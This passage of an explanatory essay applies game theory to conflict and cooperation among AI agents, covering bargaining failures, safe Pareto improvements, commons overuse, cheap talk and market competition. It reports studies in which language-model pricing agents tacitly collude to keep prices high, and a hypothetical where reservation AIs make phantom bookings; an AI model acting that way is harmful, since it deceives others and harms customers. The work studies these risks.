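If the fund agent fights now, it expects 40% of 400 machine-months, minus the 10 it would lose by fighting, which is 150. If it waits, the stronger drug agent can limit it to what it would get by fighting then, which is 10% of 300 minus 10, or 20. The drug agent can offer at most all 100 machines this month to prevent a fight. The fund agent would then get 120 in total, which is less than 150, so it attacks.

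If the fund agent had 40 machines every month, it would get 160 in total and the drug agent would get 240. Both would do better than in a fight, which would leave them with 150 and 230. The drug agent would promise this now, but next month it will have a reason to demand more. Fearon stresses that the declining side in such cases fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, even if it doesn't expect an attack. The problem could be common among AI agents, since one update can greatly change their abilities.

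A first-strike advantage has a similar effect. Suppose the drug agent wins 75% of the time if it attacks first and 45% if the fund agent does. To prefer not to attack, the drug agent needs at least 65 machines and the fund agent at least 45, which adds up to 110. No split will hold by itself when the gap between the two chances (here 30 points) is larger than the combined costs of fighting (here 20). Repeated dealings don't help if the first strike can eliminate the victim, because nobody is left to retaliate. Fearon doubts that a first-strike advantage has often been enough to start a war by itself, since states have lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thinks it more often narrows the range of splits both sides would accept and makes other problems worse.

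The commitment devices of program equilibrium would solve both cases if they worked. A drug agent that could bind its upgraded successor to a share of 60 could easily make the deal. So whether this cause of conflict persists depends less on how intelligent the agents are than on whether someone has built a way to bind them.

### Stakes that can't be divided

Some prizes seem to allow no compromise. If the agents are fighting over a single administrator account, or if each needs at least 80 of the machines to finish anything, a 60–40 split is worthless to at least one of them.

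Fearon finds this the least convincing of his three causes. The parties can usually pay each other, link the dispute to another one, take turns or draw lots. He mentions Mafia families that avoided wars by using lotteries to allocate construction contracts. In the cluster example, a lottery that the drug agent wins 60% of the time gives both agents the same odds as a fight, without the losses from fighting.

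But the loser of the lottery may have a reason to fight. If the drug agent loses, it gets nothing, while attacking would bring it 50 on average. The lottery works only if both sides can bind themselves to accept the result, so this cause of conflict is largely a commitment problem too.

### What greater intelligence would and would not fix

Jesse Clifton and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work that people can, in a 2022 sequence of posts on the Alignment Forum. They ask what would have to be true for AGIs to fight when fighting wastes resources. Either the AGIs don't consider the conflict costly, or they are capable of fighting but not capable enough to avoid it. Within these two cases, Clifton and colleagues name private information, commitment problems, miscoordination and preferences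 that favour conflict.

The first two causes might disappear if agents could disclose what they know and bind themselves. If the drug agent could prove its strength, the fund agent would offer 80 machines to a strong rival and 50 to one that didn't provide proof, and they would never fight. If the drug agent is equally likely to be weak or strong, the fund agent's average would rise from 25 machines to 35. A strong drug agent would get 80 with or without the proof, but the fund agent could give it an extra machine or two for providing it.

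Disclosure is harder when showing a strength destroys it. If the drug agent reveals the security flaw, the fund agent will repair it, and the drug agent will be back to a 60% chance and a settlement of about 50. The drug agent does better to keep quiet and fight for 80. Fearon thinks Japan was in this position before its war with Russia in 1904. The Japanese chief of staff put the chance of winning at about half, while Russian leaders were almost certain of victory. Japan could hardly correct them without revealing how it planned to win. Two AIs might do better by building a neutral program that examines both of them, reports only the odds and then deletes itself. But the fund agent would already learn from a report of 90% that it has a flaw to look for.

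Clifton and colleagues add that, while several AI systems are first becoming powerful, it may be risky for any of them to adopt technology that makes it more transparent or more tightly bound. It also remains difficult to verify what another program will do.

**Miscoordination** is possible even with perfect disclosure and commitment. Both agents can know that every split between 50 and 70 beats fighting and still disagree about which one to choose. Suppose the drug agent commits itself to demanding 68 machines and the fund agent to demanding 48. Either demand alone would leave the other side better off than a fight, but together they total 116 machines, more than there are to divide. Being cleverer doesn't obviously help, because the payoffs don't single out one split and each agent may have good reason to expect the other to yield. The race to commit first makes the problem worse.

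The last cause is a preference for conflict itself. Suppose each agent is spiteful and values each machine its rival goes without *s* times as much as a machine of its own. The drug agent then accepts a split only if it gets at least (50 + 70*s*)/(1 + *s*) machines, and the fund agent accepts only if the drug agent gets at most (70 + 50*s*)/(1 + *s*). With *s* at one half, the range of splits both accept shrinks from 50–70 to about 57–63. At *s* = 1, when each agent cares as much about hurting the other as about helping itself, only a split giving the drug agent 60 machines remains. Above that, no split is acceptable to both, so they fight.

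Mild spite therefore leaves some room for a deal, but so little that the other causes of conflict could easily eliminate it. Strong spite makes the premise of the optimist's argument false, and intelligence wouldn't change that, because a strongly spiteful agent gets what it wants by fighting. So the argument doesn't hold for every goal an agent might have. How likely agents are to be spiteful is an empirical question. Clifton and colleagues think that some training environments could select for spite, which seems plausible for training that rewards an agent only for outscoring others.

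Center on Long-Term Risk's *When is intent alignment sufficient or necessary to reduce AGI conflict?* (2022) argues that intent alignment, which means building AIs that try to do what their overseers want, isn't enough to prevent conflict. Intent-aligned AIs could adopt designs that leave their successors unable to disclose information or make commitments. They could also misunderstand what their overseers want from a negotiation after a catastrophe has left nobody able to correct them. Conversely, developers might make a misaligned AI less dangerous by training it in ways that don't encourage spite or a taste for risk.

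### Making the fight harmless

Optimists reply, with good reason, that agents can avoid the damage from miscoordination without agreeing on a split. They can agree to replace the fight with something less destructive and otherwise bargain as before. *Safe Pareto improvements for delegated game playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2022) develops this idea for players who send representatives to act for them. A safe Pareto improvement is a change to the representatives' instructions that leaves every player at least as well off as before, however the representatives would have played.

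Oesterheld and Conitzer imagine two countries that both want an oil-rich desert. Each can send an army to claim it or use its army only to defend its own borders. If both claim the desert, they go to war and each gets a payoff of −3. If only one claims it, that country gets 2 and the other gets 0. If both hold back, each gets 1. The countries could also make the same choices without raising armies. Each would then get 1 even if both claimed the desert, but a country without an army is defenseless against one that has an army.

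Under the improvement, each country tells its representative to leave the army at home, on condition that the other country does the same. It also tells the representative to treat two rival claims as if they were worth −3, perhaps by paying the representative accordingly. The new game has the same structure as the old one, so the representatives should play it the same way. Whenever they would have gone to war, they now make rival claims, which hurt nobody. Neither country has to estimate how likely the war was or say what a fair division would be.

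This assumes that representatives never choose an option that is worse whatever the other does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption is reasonable if the instructions really bind the representatives. A representative who secretly cared about the country's true payoffs would know that rival claims by both sides are now harmless, and would be more willing to make one.

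AI agents might use the idea in other forms. DiGiovanni set these out in April 2026 in *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent failures of cooperation between powerful AIs. In one of them, simulated conflict, the drug agent and the fund agent would bargain as usual. If they failed to agree, they would simulate the fight and honour its result. The drug agent would average 60 machines and the fund agent 40, ten more each than from a real fight.

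A surrogate goal protects against threats. The drug company could build an agent that minds one harmless thing, such as somebody printing a page of sevens, slightly more than losing its results. A blackmailer's best threat would then be to print the page, and carrying it out would harm nobody.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2025) uses a "token game", in which players choose symbolic moves and commit to act on the result. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) adds payments, including payments to outsiders. One of its examples is Chicken, where two drivers each dare or swerve. If both dare, each gets −9, and every other outcome gives the two of them 6 in total. The drivers agree to write down "dare" or "swerve" instead of doing it, and always to take a real outcome worth 6 in total. If both write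 "dare", they together pay 24 to whoever holds a certain contract, which leaves each with −9, the same as if both had really dared.

The drivers sell this contract to an outsider before they play. If each dares one time in six, both dare with probability 1/36, so the contract is worth 24 × 1/36 = 2/3. The drivers can split that sum as pure gain, because value that a crash would have destroyed now goes to someone. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that if an outsider is willing to pay for such a contract, an improvement exists in nearly every game where one side's gain isn't always the other's loss.

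### Why agents might refuse a safe improvement

An agent may refuse a change that would help everyone. If the drug agent counts on the simulated fight, a breakdown in talks is worth 60 machines to it instead of 50, so it will reject an offer of 55 that it would otherwise have accepted. The fund agent can foresee this, so it has reason to agree to a simulated fight only if it can verify that the drug agent's demands are the same as they would have been without one.

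*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies programs that make their usual demands and propose a better outcome if those demands clash. Under certain assumptions, each agent prefers to use such a program, and none does worse than if it had given in to the other's demand. With the clashing demands of 68 and 48, the drug agent would be sure of 52 machines and the fund agent of 32. Each gets only two more than it would from a fight, but the guarantee would matter far more if a fight were catastrophic. The assumptions are strong, though. Agents must be able to check how the other's program would have responded to different programs, and they must not expect agents that refuse the scheme to bargain harder against those that accept it.

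There may also be several safe improvements, each better for a different party, so the agents have to bargain over which one to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested this on randomly generated two-player games, 50,000 of each size. Allowing payments between players made safe improvements larger and much more common, but it also tended to make choosing among them harder, because the players could use payments to shift gains from one to the other. This bargaining problem is milder than the original one because the agents are now dividing a gain, but they could still fail to agree and go back to fighting.

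The transparency that safe improvements rely on can also make aggressive commitments more attractive, as the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* notes. Some people reply that a rational agent would adopt a policy of never giving in to threats, leaving others no reason to make them. But the threatener may have committed itself earlier, when it expected the other agent to follow a different policy, according to a discussion of the Center on Long-Term Risk's agenda. Both sides would then be bound by their commitments, and the threatener would carry out its threat.

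DiGiovanni thinks that advanced AIs will probably use safe improvements without being pushed, but that this is far from certain because earlier decisions could rule these improvements out. For example, developers might sensibly guard against misalignment by forbidding an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war then killed everyone who could give approval, the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal, even if doing so would spare both sides further damage. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests writing an exception for that case into the rule beforehand.

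## Does a shared system break down when each agent optimises alone?

Agents can also harm each other without quarrelling. A driver who joins a traffic jam delays the people behind without bearing them any ill will. The system claim concerns this kind of harm, where a system that all the agents depend on breaks down because each pursues its own goal. Its defenders argue partly from shared resources and partly from communication, which may fail when agents with conflicting goals can no longer believe each other.

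### What overuse costs

Suppose the cluster's operator abolishes the quotas and lets every agent load as many batches of work as it likes. Each batch slows the others down, so a batch is worth 12 minus *Q*, the total number loaded. The whole day's work is then worth *Q*(12 − *Q*). This is highest when *Q* is 6, which makes each batch worth 6 and the day's work worth 36.

Economists call a resource like this a commons, or common-pool resource, because it is hard to keep users out and whatever one user takes is no longer there for the rest. Suppose the drug agent and the fund agent are the only users, and each gets 18 by loading three batches. If the drug agent loads a fourth, all seven batches are worth 5 each, so the drug agent gets 20 and the fund agent gets 15. The extra batch adds 5 and takes 6 off the combined value of the other six, but the fund agent bears half of that loss.

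The fund agent has the same reason to load more. They stop at four batches each, because if either loaded a fifth, its payoff would fall from 16 to 15. Their combined payoff is then 32. In general, if an agent expects the others to load *X* batches in total, its payoff from loading *q* batches is *q*(12 − *X* − *q*), which is highest at *q* = (12 − *X*)/2. When *n* agents all choose *q* this way, each loads 12/(*n* + 1).

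| Independent users | Batches loaded | Total value | Share of the best value lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 36 | None |
| 2 | 8 | 32 | 11% |
| 5 | 10 | 20 | 44% |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 69% |
| 99 | 11.88 | 1.4 | 96% |

Waste therefore grows with the number of users, but a cluster that delivers 32 out of a possible 36 has not broken down. With 99 users it is fair to say that the cluster has stopped working, since the agents fill it almost completely and gain next to nothing. Even then, the cluster itself is as good as new the next morning. If most of the agents left overnight, the few that stayed would find it as productive as ever. (For some kinds of shared system, there are also proven limits on how much selfish behaviour can waste.)

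### When a commons can collapse

A shared resource suffers a lasting collapse only if using it now leaves less for later. Machine time doesn't meet this condition, because unused hours can't be saved and overloading one hour doesn't affect the next. Fish stocks do, because their growth depends on how many fish are left. Suppose a stock of *S* units grows by 0.4*S*(1 − *S*/100) a year. It can't grow beyond 100 units, and it grows fastest at 50, when it adds 10 a year.

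Equally selfish fishers can sustain a stock or exhaust it, depending on how many of them there are. Two fishers who together take 8 a year take more than the best total of 6, but the stock settles at about 72 and can supply them indefinitely. Eleven fishers who together take 11 a year take more than the fish can ever replace. Starting from a full stock, more than half of the fish would remain after 18 years, and the last would be caught in the fortieth year.

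The two fishers are not entirely safe either. If disease cuts the stock below about 28, a catch of 8 is more than it can regrow, and it dwindles to nothing. With a catch of 6, the threshold is about 18, so restraint makes collapse less likely without ruling it out. (All this assumes that the fishers keep up their catch as fish become scarce. If they give up when fish are hard to find, some of the stock may survive.)

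For AI agents, then, a lot depends on whether a shared resource recovers once overuse stops, as machine time does, or can stay depleted, as fish stocks can. A public website that agents overload on Monday can work normally on Tuesday, but the volunteers who check bug reports for a free software project may not come back after agents send them too many bad ones.

### What users of real commons do

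In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin argued that herders who share an open pasture will inevitably ruin it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues tested this claim against case studies. They screened more than 500 and analysed those with enough detail, including 47 irrigation systems and 44 groups of inshore fishers. Of the 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well, a higher proportion than among the government-run systems. Thirty-three of the fishing groups had made informal rules about who could fish where and how, while the other 11 had no organisation.

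The rules varied so much from place to place that Ostrom gave up looking for particular ones that always worked. The long-lived systems shared more general principles. People knew who was entitled to use the resource and where its boundaries were. Most users could take part in changing the rules, and the monitors either were users or answered to them. Penalties started low and rose for repeat offenders. She found no cases of the permanent retaliation that game theorists often use to explain cooperation. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor-Tomás later reviewed over 100 studies of these principles, and about two-thirds of the studies supported them.

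This is strong evidence against Hardin's inevitable ruin. It counts less against the system claim, because the users who avoided ruin mostly did so by making rules and keeping to them, which is cooperation in the working sense. Ostrom also found that users who don't know one another and can't communicate do overuse a commons, much as simple models of selfish behaviour predict. In her laboratory version, a group of eight people would have done best by investing 36 tokens in the commons in total. Theory predicted that they would invest 64, and they invested even more. Letting them talk reduced the overuse, even though their promises weren't binding.

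Cases like these suggest that AI agents might have trouble in an open network where they can change their names, because such a network has no clear list of users. The cases can't establish that every commons without rules fails.

### An argument that needs no scarce resource

Trivedi and colleagues make a more general argument, which doesn't depend on a resource running out. They argue against "solipsistic" superintelligence, an extremely capable system designed as if the world doesn't respond to it. They imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027, when three AI reservation systems have learned to make phantom bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' systems overbook in response, and pricing programs treat the phantom bookings as real demand. Although every system does exactly what its designers asked, hundreds of people can't get dinner while fully booked restaurants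 have empty tables.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Deploying a capable AI system changes how the people, institutions and programs around it behave.
2. The harder the system exploits patterns in past behaviour, the faster those changes destroy the patterns.
3. The system can't solve this by predicting everyone's responses and choosing the outcome alone. It has to take part in a process that others take part in too.
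4. So in a world of many humans and many AIs, lasting good outcomes require cooperation.

The best-supported premise is that deploying a system changes how others behave. Designers commonly model the world as a Markov decision process, in which fixed rules determine how actions change the situation and what reward they bring. These rules do not depend on the system's policy π, its way of choosing actions. Once others respond to π, the rules may change, which Trivedi and colleagues call endogenous non-stationarity. The "train-test-deploy gap" is *J*₀(π) − *J*₁(π), where *J*₀(π) is how well the policy does on data from before deployment and *J*₁(π) is how well it does once others have adapted. Search engines and the people who game their rankings have been adapting to each other for decades, and devices that let car insurers monitor driving can change how people drive. An agent too minor to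 notice would provoke little response, but the premise is hard to deny for a powerful and widely used system.

The claim that exploiting a pattern destroys it needs more care. Trivedi and colleagues call a system self-undermining if the change that most improves *J*₀ makes *J*₁ worse (∇*J*₀ · ∇*J*₁ < 0). They show that this happens under four conditions: others respond as well as they can, their responses vary smoothly with the system's policy, the patterns the system exploits last only while others stay the same, and the responses hurt the system. They also require exploitation to be "sufficiently aggressive", but the proof actually needs the others' response to be large enough to outweigh the system's gain. With that condition, the result is correct but comes close to assuming what it proves.

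Suppose that a reservation system makes *x* phantom bookings a night, each of which would secure one more table if the restaurants did nothing. If the restaurants' countermeasures take away half a table per phantom booking, the system keeps half its gain and still benefits from every booking it adds. If they instead take away *x*²/20 tables, its losses grow faster than the number of bookings. The system then gains *x* − *x*²/20 tables, which is 5 when it makes 10 phantom bookings, zero when it makes 20, and negative beyond that. A system that had learned only from old data would keep adding bookings. One that adjusted to its results would stop at 10, where its gain is greatest, but would still make those 10 every night. This premise is therefore a good argument against systems that stop learning when they are deployed, but a much weaker one against selfish systems.

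### Prediction and participation

Trivedi and colleagues give three reasons why even a more capable system would fail if it tried to model the others' responses in advance. It would have no data on a situation that its own arrival creates. People who know about a prediction may react to it and make it wrong. And there are too many people, institutions and programs to model together, each of them modelling the others.

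Despite these serious difficulties, a prediction can allow for its own effects. Suppose an app forecasts that *F* people will visit a street of restaurants, and the forecast puts some of them off, so that 120 − *F*/2 people come. A forecast of 80 then comes true, because 120 − 80/2 = 80. The forecaster has to know how people react, and the lack of data makes this difficult. But a system that makes modest predictions and corrects them every day can often benefit from them without foreseeing every consequence.

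Their other objection, which would apply even if prediction were perfect, is about legitimacy. People in open societies expect to be able to challenge important decisions, and Trivedi and colleagues treat this as a limit on which solutions are admissible. That sounds like the moral claim, though they also make a factual one, that people will resist, evade or abandon an arrangement they consider illegitimate until it falls apart. This is often true of markets and courts, but people have also lived for generations under arrangements they hated, because resisting was too dangerous. Two agents on a cluster might have no opinion about legitimacy, although their owners probably would.

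### When adaptation becomes breakdown

Constant adaptation is not in itself a breakdown, even if every pattern an agent exploits disappears. Trivedi and colleagues note that financial markets are already a bit like this, since traders tend to remove any regularity they can profit from. The hedge fund's agent needs so much computing time partly because its old trading rules keep failing. The stock exchange still works, and most economists would say it works better as a result, because prices reflect new information sooner.

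Optimising alone can cause a breakdown, though. In the earlier example of a cluster with eleven users, each agent loads one batch in equilibrium. If each instead starts at 1.1 batches, and then every day loads whatever would have been best against the others' total from the day before, they all load 0.5 the next day, then 3.5, then nothing, then 6, and then keep alternating between nothing and 6. If batches are worthless once the total reaches 12, the cluster produces nothing on either kind of day, because it is either unused or overloaded. Trivedi and colleagues describe a similar problem in electricity grids, where many automated devices respond to the same price at once and then all withdraw together.

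This breakdown comes from each agent optimising alone, but the agents could end it without agreeing on anything. If each moved only a quarter of the way towards its best reply every day, the swings would halve each day and the cluster would settle at one batch each. A cautious agent also does better among agents that overreact. If one agent always loaded three batches, it would get 27 on the idle days, while the others would never get anything.

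Trivedi and colleagues are more worried about a system that enters a bad state and stays there. They define equilibrium selection risk as the welfare of the equilibrium a system leaves, minus the welfare of the one it enters. In a stag hunt, for example, an agent does better by holding back only if more than half of its partners hold back too. Suppose that 55 of 100 agents hold back, and a company adds 15 that always overdraw. The share holding back drops to 48%, so those agents would now do better to stop. If everyone ends up overdrawing, welfare per pair is 2, compared with 6 when everyone holds back, and no agent can gain by holding back alone.

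The same arithmetic works in the other direction. If only 45 of the 100 hold back and a company adds 15 that always do, the share rises to 52%, and the population can tip towards restraint. The risk, as defined, is then negative. To conclude that selfish systems tip populations away from restraint, we need evidence about which way they usually push. Trivedi and colleagues cite recommendation systems that increase polarisation, and pricing programs that learn to keep prices high without communicating. These cases are worrying, but a market with high prices can be very stable, even though it harms customers. Their closest example of a breakdown is the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and mostly recovered within the hour.

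The premises support a warning that a system built for a world that doesn't respond to it may do worse than its tests suggest, and may leave others worse off too. They don't establish that cooperation is necessary, because caution, outside regulation or luck might also keep things working. They do support the more modest conclusion in the abstract listed under *Position* in the conference record, that such a superintelligence "cannot guarantee" cooperation.

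### How much rivals can tell each other

Talking helped people in Ostrom's laboratory, so agents that could no longer believe each other might lose one of their best ways to repair a shared system. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and can't be checked. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information such messages can carry between parties whose interests differ.

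Suppose the drug agent knows what fraction *t* of the cluster it will need tomorrow, and the operator, who reserves the machines, knows only that every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. The operator wants to reserve exactly *t*. The drug agent wants a safety margin, so its ideal is *t* + *b*, where *b* is its bias. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the reservation and its own ideal.

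Complete honesty can't last here. If the operator believed every report, a drug agent that needed 40% and had a bias of 1/20 would report 45%. If the operator then subtracted 5 points from every report, the agent would report 50%. But a vaguer message can stay honest. In an MIT OpenCourseWare lecture, the professor shows that an agent can truthfully say whether *t* is below or above a cutoff of 1/2 − 2*b*. With *b* = 1/20, the cutoff is 0.4. The operator reserves the midpoint of each range, which is 0.2 after hearing "low" and 0.7 after hearing "high". An agent at exactly 0.4 wants 0.45, which is equally far from both. Below the cutoff, the amount it wants is closer to 0.2, so it prefers to say "low", and above the cutoff it prefers to say "high".

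With more messages, each range has to be 4*b* wider than the one below it, to offset the temptation to exaggerate. For *N* messages, the lowest range is therefore

(1 − 2*bN*(*N* − 1))/*N*

wide, and this must be more than zero. At *b* = 1/20, three messages fit, with cutoffs at 2/15 and 7/15, but a fourth would require a range of negative width. At *b* = 1/4 even two don't fit, so the agent can't tell the operator anything. Crawford and Sobel also proved that, before the sender learns *t*, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. There is always another equilibrium in which the operator ignores everything and the agent therefore has no reason to say anything useful. If the two sides' interests are completely opposed, lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare add, this is the only kind.

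A conflict of interest therefore makes cheap talk less precise, and a large enough conflict makes it uninformative. When the conflict is smaller, agents that don't cooperate can still communicate some truthful information, because the sender benefits from telling the truth.

Language models are more forthcoming than this. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, gave eight of them the sender's role and collected 39,569 messages. The models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much as the most informative equilibrium allows, usually by stating the true number plus their own bias, which a receiver can easily subtract. When the researchers told them how many ranges to use, the four reasoning models could often name the correct ones, but none of them adopted the strategy unprompted. It would be rash to count on this honesty, because the study assumed a receiver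 that had learned to decode each model's messages, and being vague with such a receiver doesn't pay. (Talk can help even where incentives conflict more sharply: Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, found that non-binding messages raised small models' payoffs in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.)

### Does reliable communication need cooperation?

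Holyoak proposes in *Cooperative Stability as an Epistemic Prerequisite for Truly-Intelligent Communication Between Advanced Systems* that advanced AI systems can keep exchanging reliable information only if their relations are cooperative. "Cooperative stability" means that agents who deal with each other repeatedly have less incentive to exploit or destabilise one another. "Epistemic coherence" is the degree to which their messages stay accurate and consistent and reveal the models behind them. Holyoak sets out three hypotheses: that the two rise together, that they are unrelated, and that competition improves communication by exposing errors. Holyoak plans to test these by comparing simulated populations with cooperative, neutral and competitive incentives, but reports no results.

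Crawford and Sobel's model gives some reason to expect the first result, at least for cheap talk. But the proposed test could not show that cooperation is a prerequisite. Holyoak writes that cooperation is "structurally necessary" if hostile instability degrades communication, but it might only be helpful, because communication that gets worse as conflict increases may still be good enough to use. The test may also be circular, because Holyoak would measure cooperative stability partly by how often agents defect. If a misleading message counts as a defection, the measures of stability and communication will be linked by definition.

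The bigger problem is that agents can communicate by means other than cheap talk. One is a costly signal, such as mobilising an army, which can require a liar to give up more than it would gain by lying. Suppose that running a job today is worth 10 to the drug agent if the job is urgent and 4 if it is routine. The agent would call the job urgent in either case, so the operator can't rely on its claim. If the agent has to give up machine time next week that is worth 6 to it in order to run the job today, it will accept only if the job is urgent. The operator then learns the truth even if the agent cares nothing for anyone else, and other users can have the machine time it gives up.

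Evidence that the receiver can check may work even better. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with models of "verifiable disclosure", in which agents can withhold information but can't lie. Suppose the drug agent can show the operator a tamper-proof log of what it needs, and the operator assumes it needs nothing if it doesn't. With a bias of 1/4, an agent that needs 60% of the cluster would like 85%, but it shows the log because it gets 60% by doing so and nothing otherwise. The same holds at every level of need, even though cheap talk would convey nothing with a bias this large.

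A proof checker is a program that verifies each step of a formal proof, and its result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof or why. The drug agent could send the fund agent a new scheduling program with a proof that it never gives either of them more than half of the machines. If the fund agent trusts the checker and agrees that the formal statement expresses that guarantee, it can accept the proof even if it distrusts the drug agent. Without a checker, a fund agent with no time to study a long proof would have to rely on the drug agent's reputation.

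A rival can still choose which true things to prove and keep quiet about the rest. Someone also still has to check that the cluster is running the program the proof is about. Many things agents want to know aren't mathematical. If the drug agent says it will leave the fund agent's jobs alone next week, there may be nothing to verify yet, so the fund agent has to consider what the drug agent would gain by lying.

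## Can rivalry be stable and productive?

Rivals can share a valley, a road network or a market for a very long time, even if neither trusts anything the other says. If this is common, the system claim isn't true in general. In markets the opposite may even be true, because buyers usually do better when sellers refuse to cooperate with each other.

### Hawks and doves

In the 1970s the biologist John Maynard Smith and his colleagues used a game now called hawk–dove to explain how animals contest food and territory. Two animals meet over a prize worth 4 points. A hawk fights until it wins or gets hurt, and an injured animal loses 10 points. A dove displays but retreats if the other animal attacks. Two hawks have an even chance of winning, so each averages (4 − 10)/2 = −3. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets 4 and the dove gets 0. Two doves average 2 each.

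If a proportion *h* of the population are hawks, a hawk averages −3*h* + 4(1 − *h*) = 4 − 7*h* per meeting, and a dove averages 2(1 − *h*) = 2 − 2*h*. Both average 1.2 when *h* is 40%. If hawks increase to 50%, they average 0.5 and doves average 1, so the proportion of hawks falls again. If hawks drop to 30%, they average 1.9 and doves average 1.4, so the proportion of hawks recovers.

In a population of only doves, each would earn 2 per meeting, but a hawk that joined them would earn 4, so hawks would spread. The population with 40% hawks is stable but wasteful, since 16% of its meetings end in a fight and its members earn 40% less than they would if all were doves.

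Most of this population are doves. Even if their restraint holds it together, as a defender of the system claim could argue, they aren't giving anything up. At 40% hawks, a dove earns exactly what a hawk does, and it retreats from hawks because it would lose 3 on average by fighting them.

If an injury lowered a fighter's payoff by 40 instead of 10, only 10% of the population would be hawks and the average payoff would rise to 1.8, so more dangerous fights would leave everyone better off. If an injury lowered it by only 3, hawks would take over completely and their average payoff would be 0.5. This is discouraging for software agents, because one that can restart from a backup after losing a fight may hardly be hurt.

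### How much selfish drivers can waste

In some systems, the damage that selfish choices can do has a proven limit. The standard example goes back to the economist Arthur Pigou. Many drivers travel between two towns, and each can take one of two roads. One always takes an hour. The other is shorter but narrow, and takes *x* hours when a fraction *x* of the drivers use it. Since the narrow road never takes longer than the other, everybody uses it, and the trip takes everybody an hour.

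If half the drivers took each road, half would still need an hour, but the others would need only 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, so selfish driving makes the average trip 60/45, or 4/3, as long as the best possible average. Computer scientists call this ratio the price of anarchy. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it can't exceed 4/3, the ratio for Pigou's two roads, in a road network of any size or layout where travel times rise in a straight line with traffic.

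The limit depends on how sharply congestion builds up. If the narrow road took *x*¹⁰ hours, it would have almost no delays until nearly everyone used it, and selfish driving would take about 3.5 times as much total time as the best routing. Roughgarden and Tardos show that, even in cases like this, selfish drivers never spend more total time than twice as many drivers would spend on optimally planned routes. An operator who can't control the traffic may therefore be able to make up for selfishness by building more capacity.

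These theorems also assume a fixed amount of traffic. The agents on the cluster without quotas chose how much work to load as well as where to send it, which is how 99 of them could waste 96% of its value. Selfish agents can therefore do a lot of harm. But a system in which everyone takes a third longer than necessary still works, and many real systems are probably like that.

### When cooperation harms everyone else

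Markets provide the strongest case for rivalry, because rival sellers produce more than cooperating sellers would. Suppose that some sellers together produce *Q* units of a good at no cost, and that the price is 12 − *Q*. Their joint income is *Q*(12 − *Q*), the same formula as for the cluster without quotas, and independent sellers overshoot the *Q* that maximizes it in the same way. The lost value disappeared on the cluster, but in a market it goes to the buyers, who pay less and get more.

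The first unit is worth almost 12 to its buyer, and each later unit is worth slightly less. The total value of *Q* units is 12*Q* − *Q*²/2, however buyers and sellers divide it.

| Sellers | Output | Price | Sellers' income | Buyers' gain | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel | 6 | 6 | 36 | 18 | 54 |
| Two rivals | 8 | 4 | 32 | 32 | 64 |
| Eleven rivals | 11 | 1 | 11 | 60.5 | 71.5 |

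Two rivals that form a cartel gain 4 between them, while their customers lose 14. The sellers face a Prisoner's Dilemma with the same payoffs as on the cluster without quotas: each gets 18 if both hold back and 16 if both overshoot, while a seller that overshoots alone gets 20. Economists who favour competition hope the sellers will defect, but they have some reason to worry that the cartel will last. The threshold for sustaining it through permanent retaliation is a modest (20 − 18)/(20 − 16) = 1/2, the same as on the cluster.

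More rivals aren't always better, though, because rivals duplicate one another's work, and the calculation above leaves that out. If it cost each seller 1 to stay in business, eleven rivals would produce a total benefit of 60.5, while two would produce 62. But if those two formed a cartel, they would produce only 52.

### Pricing agents that stop competing

Researchers can now test by experiment whether AI sellers would compete. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and colleagues let two programs set prices in a simulated market. The programs used Q-learning, a method that estimates by trial and error how much each action will earn in the long run. They settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. When one cut its price, a period of low prices followed before both gradually returned to high ones.

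Such programs need long and costly training, and competitors can exploit them easily. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, tested pairs of GPT-4 agents, which lack these drawbacks. The agents set prices for 300 rounds, with instructions to maximise long-run profit and no mention of colluding or retaliating. They could affect each other only through their prices, and they quickly began to charge more than the competitive price. They did so partly to avoid a price war. When the researchers rewound the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars, the agent set higher prices than it had the first time.

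The problem has persisted with more capable models. When Fish and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, compared with 1.47 under competition and 1.92 under a monopolist who owned both firms.

High prices seem to be fragile in some markets. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1 as sellers. Two patient sellers charged 22% more than the competitive price. With three sellers this rose to 36%, but it fell to 11% with four and 3% with five. Differences between two sellers often lowered prices too. Prices were only 10% above the competitive level when one seller was patient and the other was not, and 7% above it when one had less market data. A difference in model size had almost no effect.

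Four sellers are not enough to guarantee competition, however. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, ran four-seller markets with small, cheap models. A seller that dropped its price to 1.50 while the other three charged the monopoly price would have raised its profit from 0.20 to 0.34 and cut each rival's to 0.08. Yet four copies of Claude Haiku 4.5 captured 79% of the extra profit a monopoly would have brought, and four copies of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 72%. DeepSeek's model captured 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none, but buyers didn't benefit because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level.

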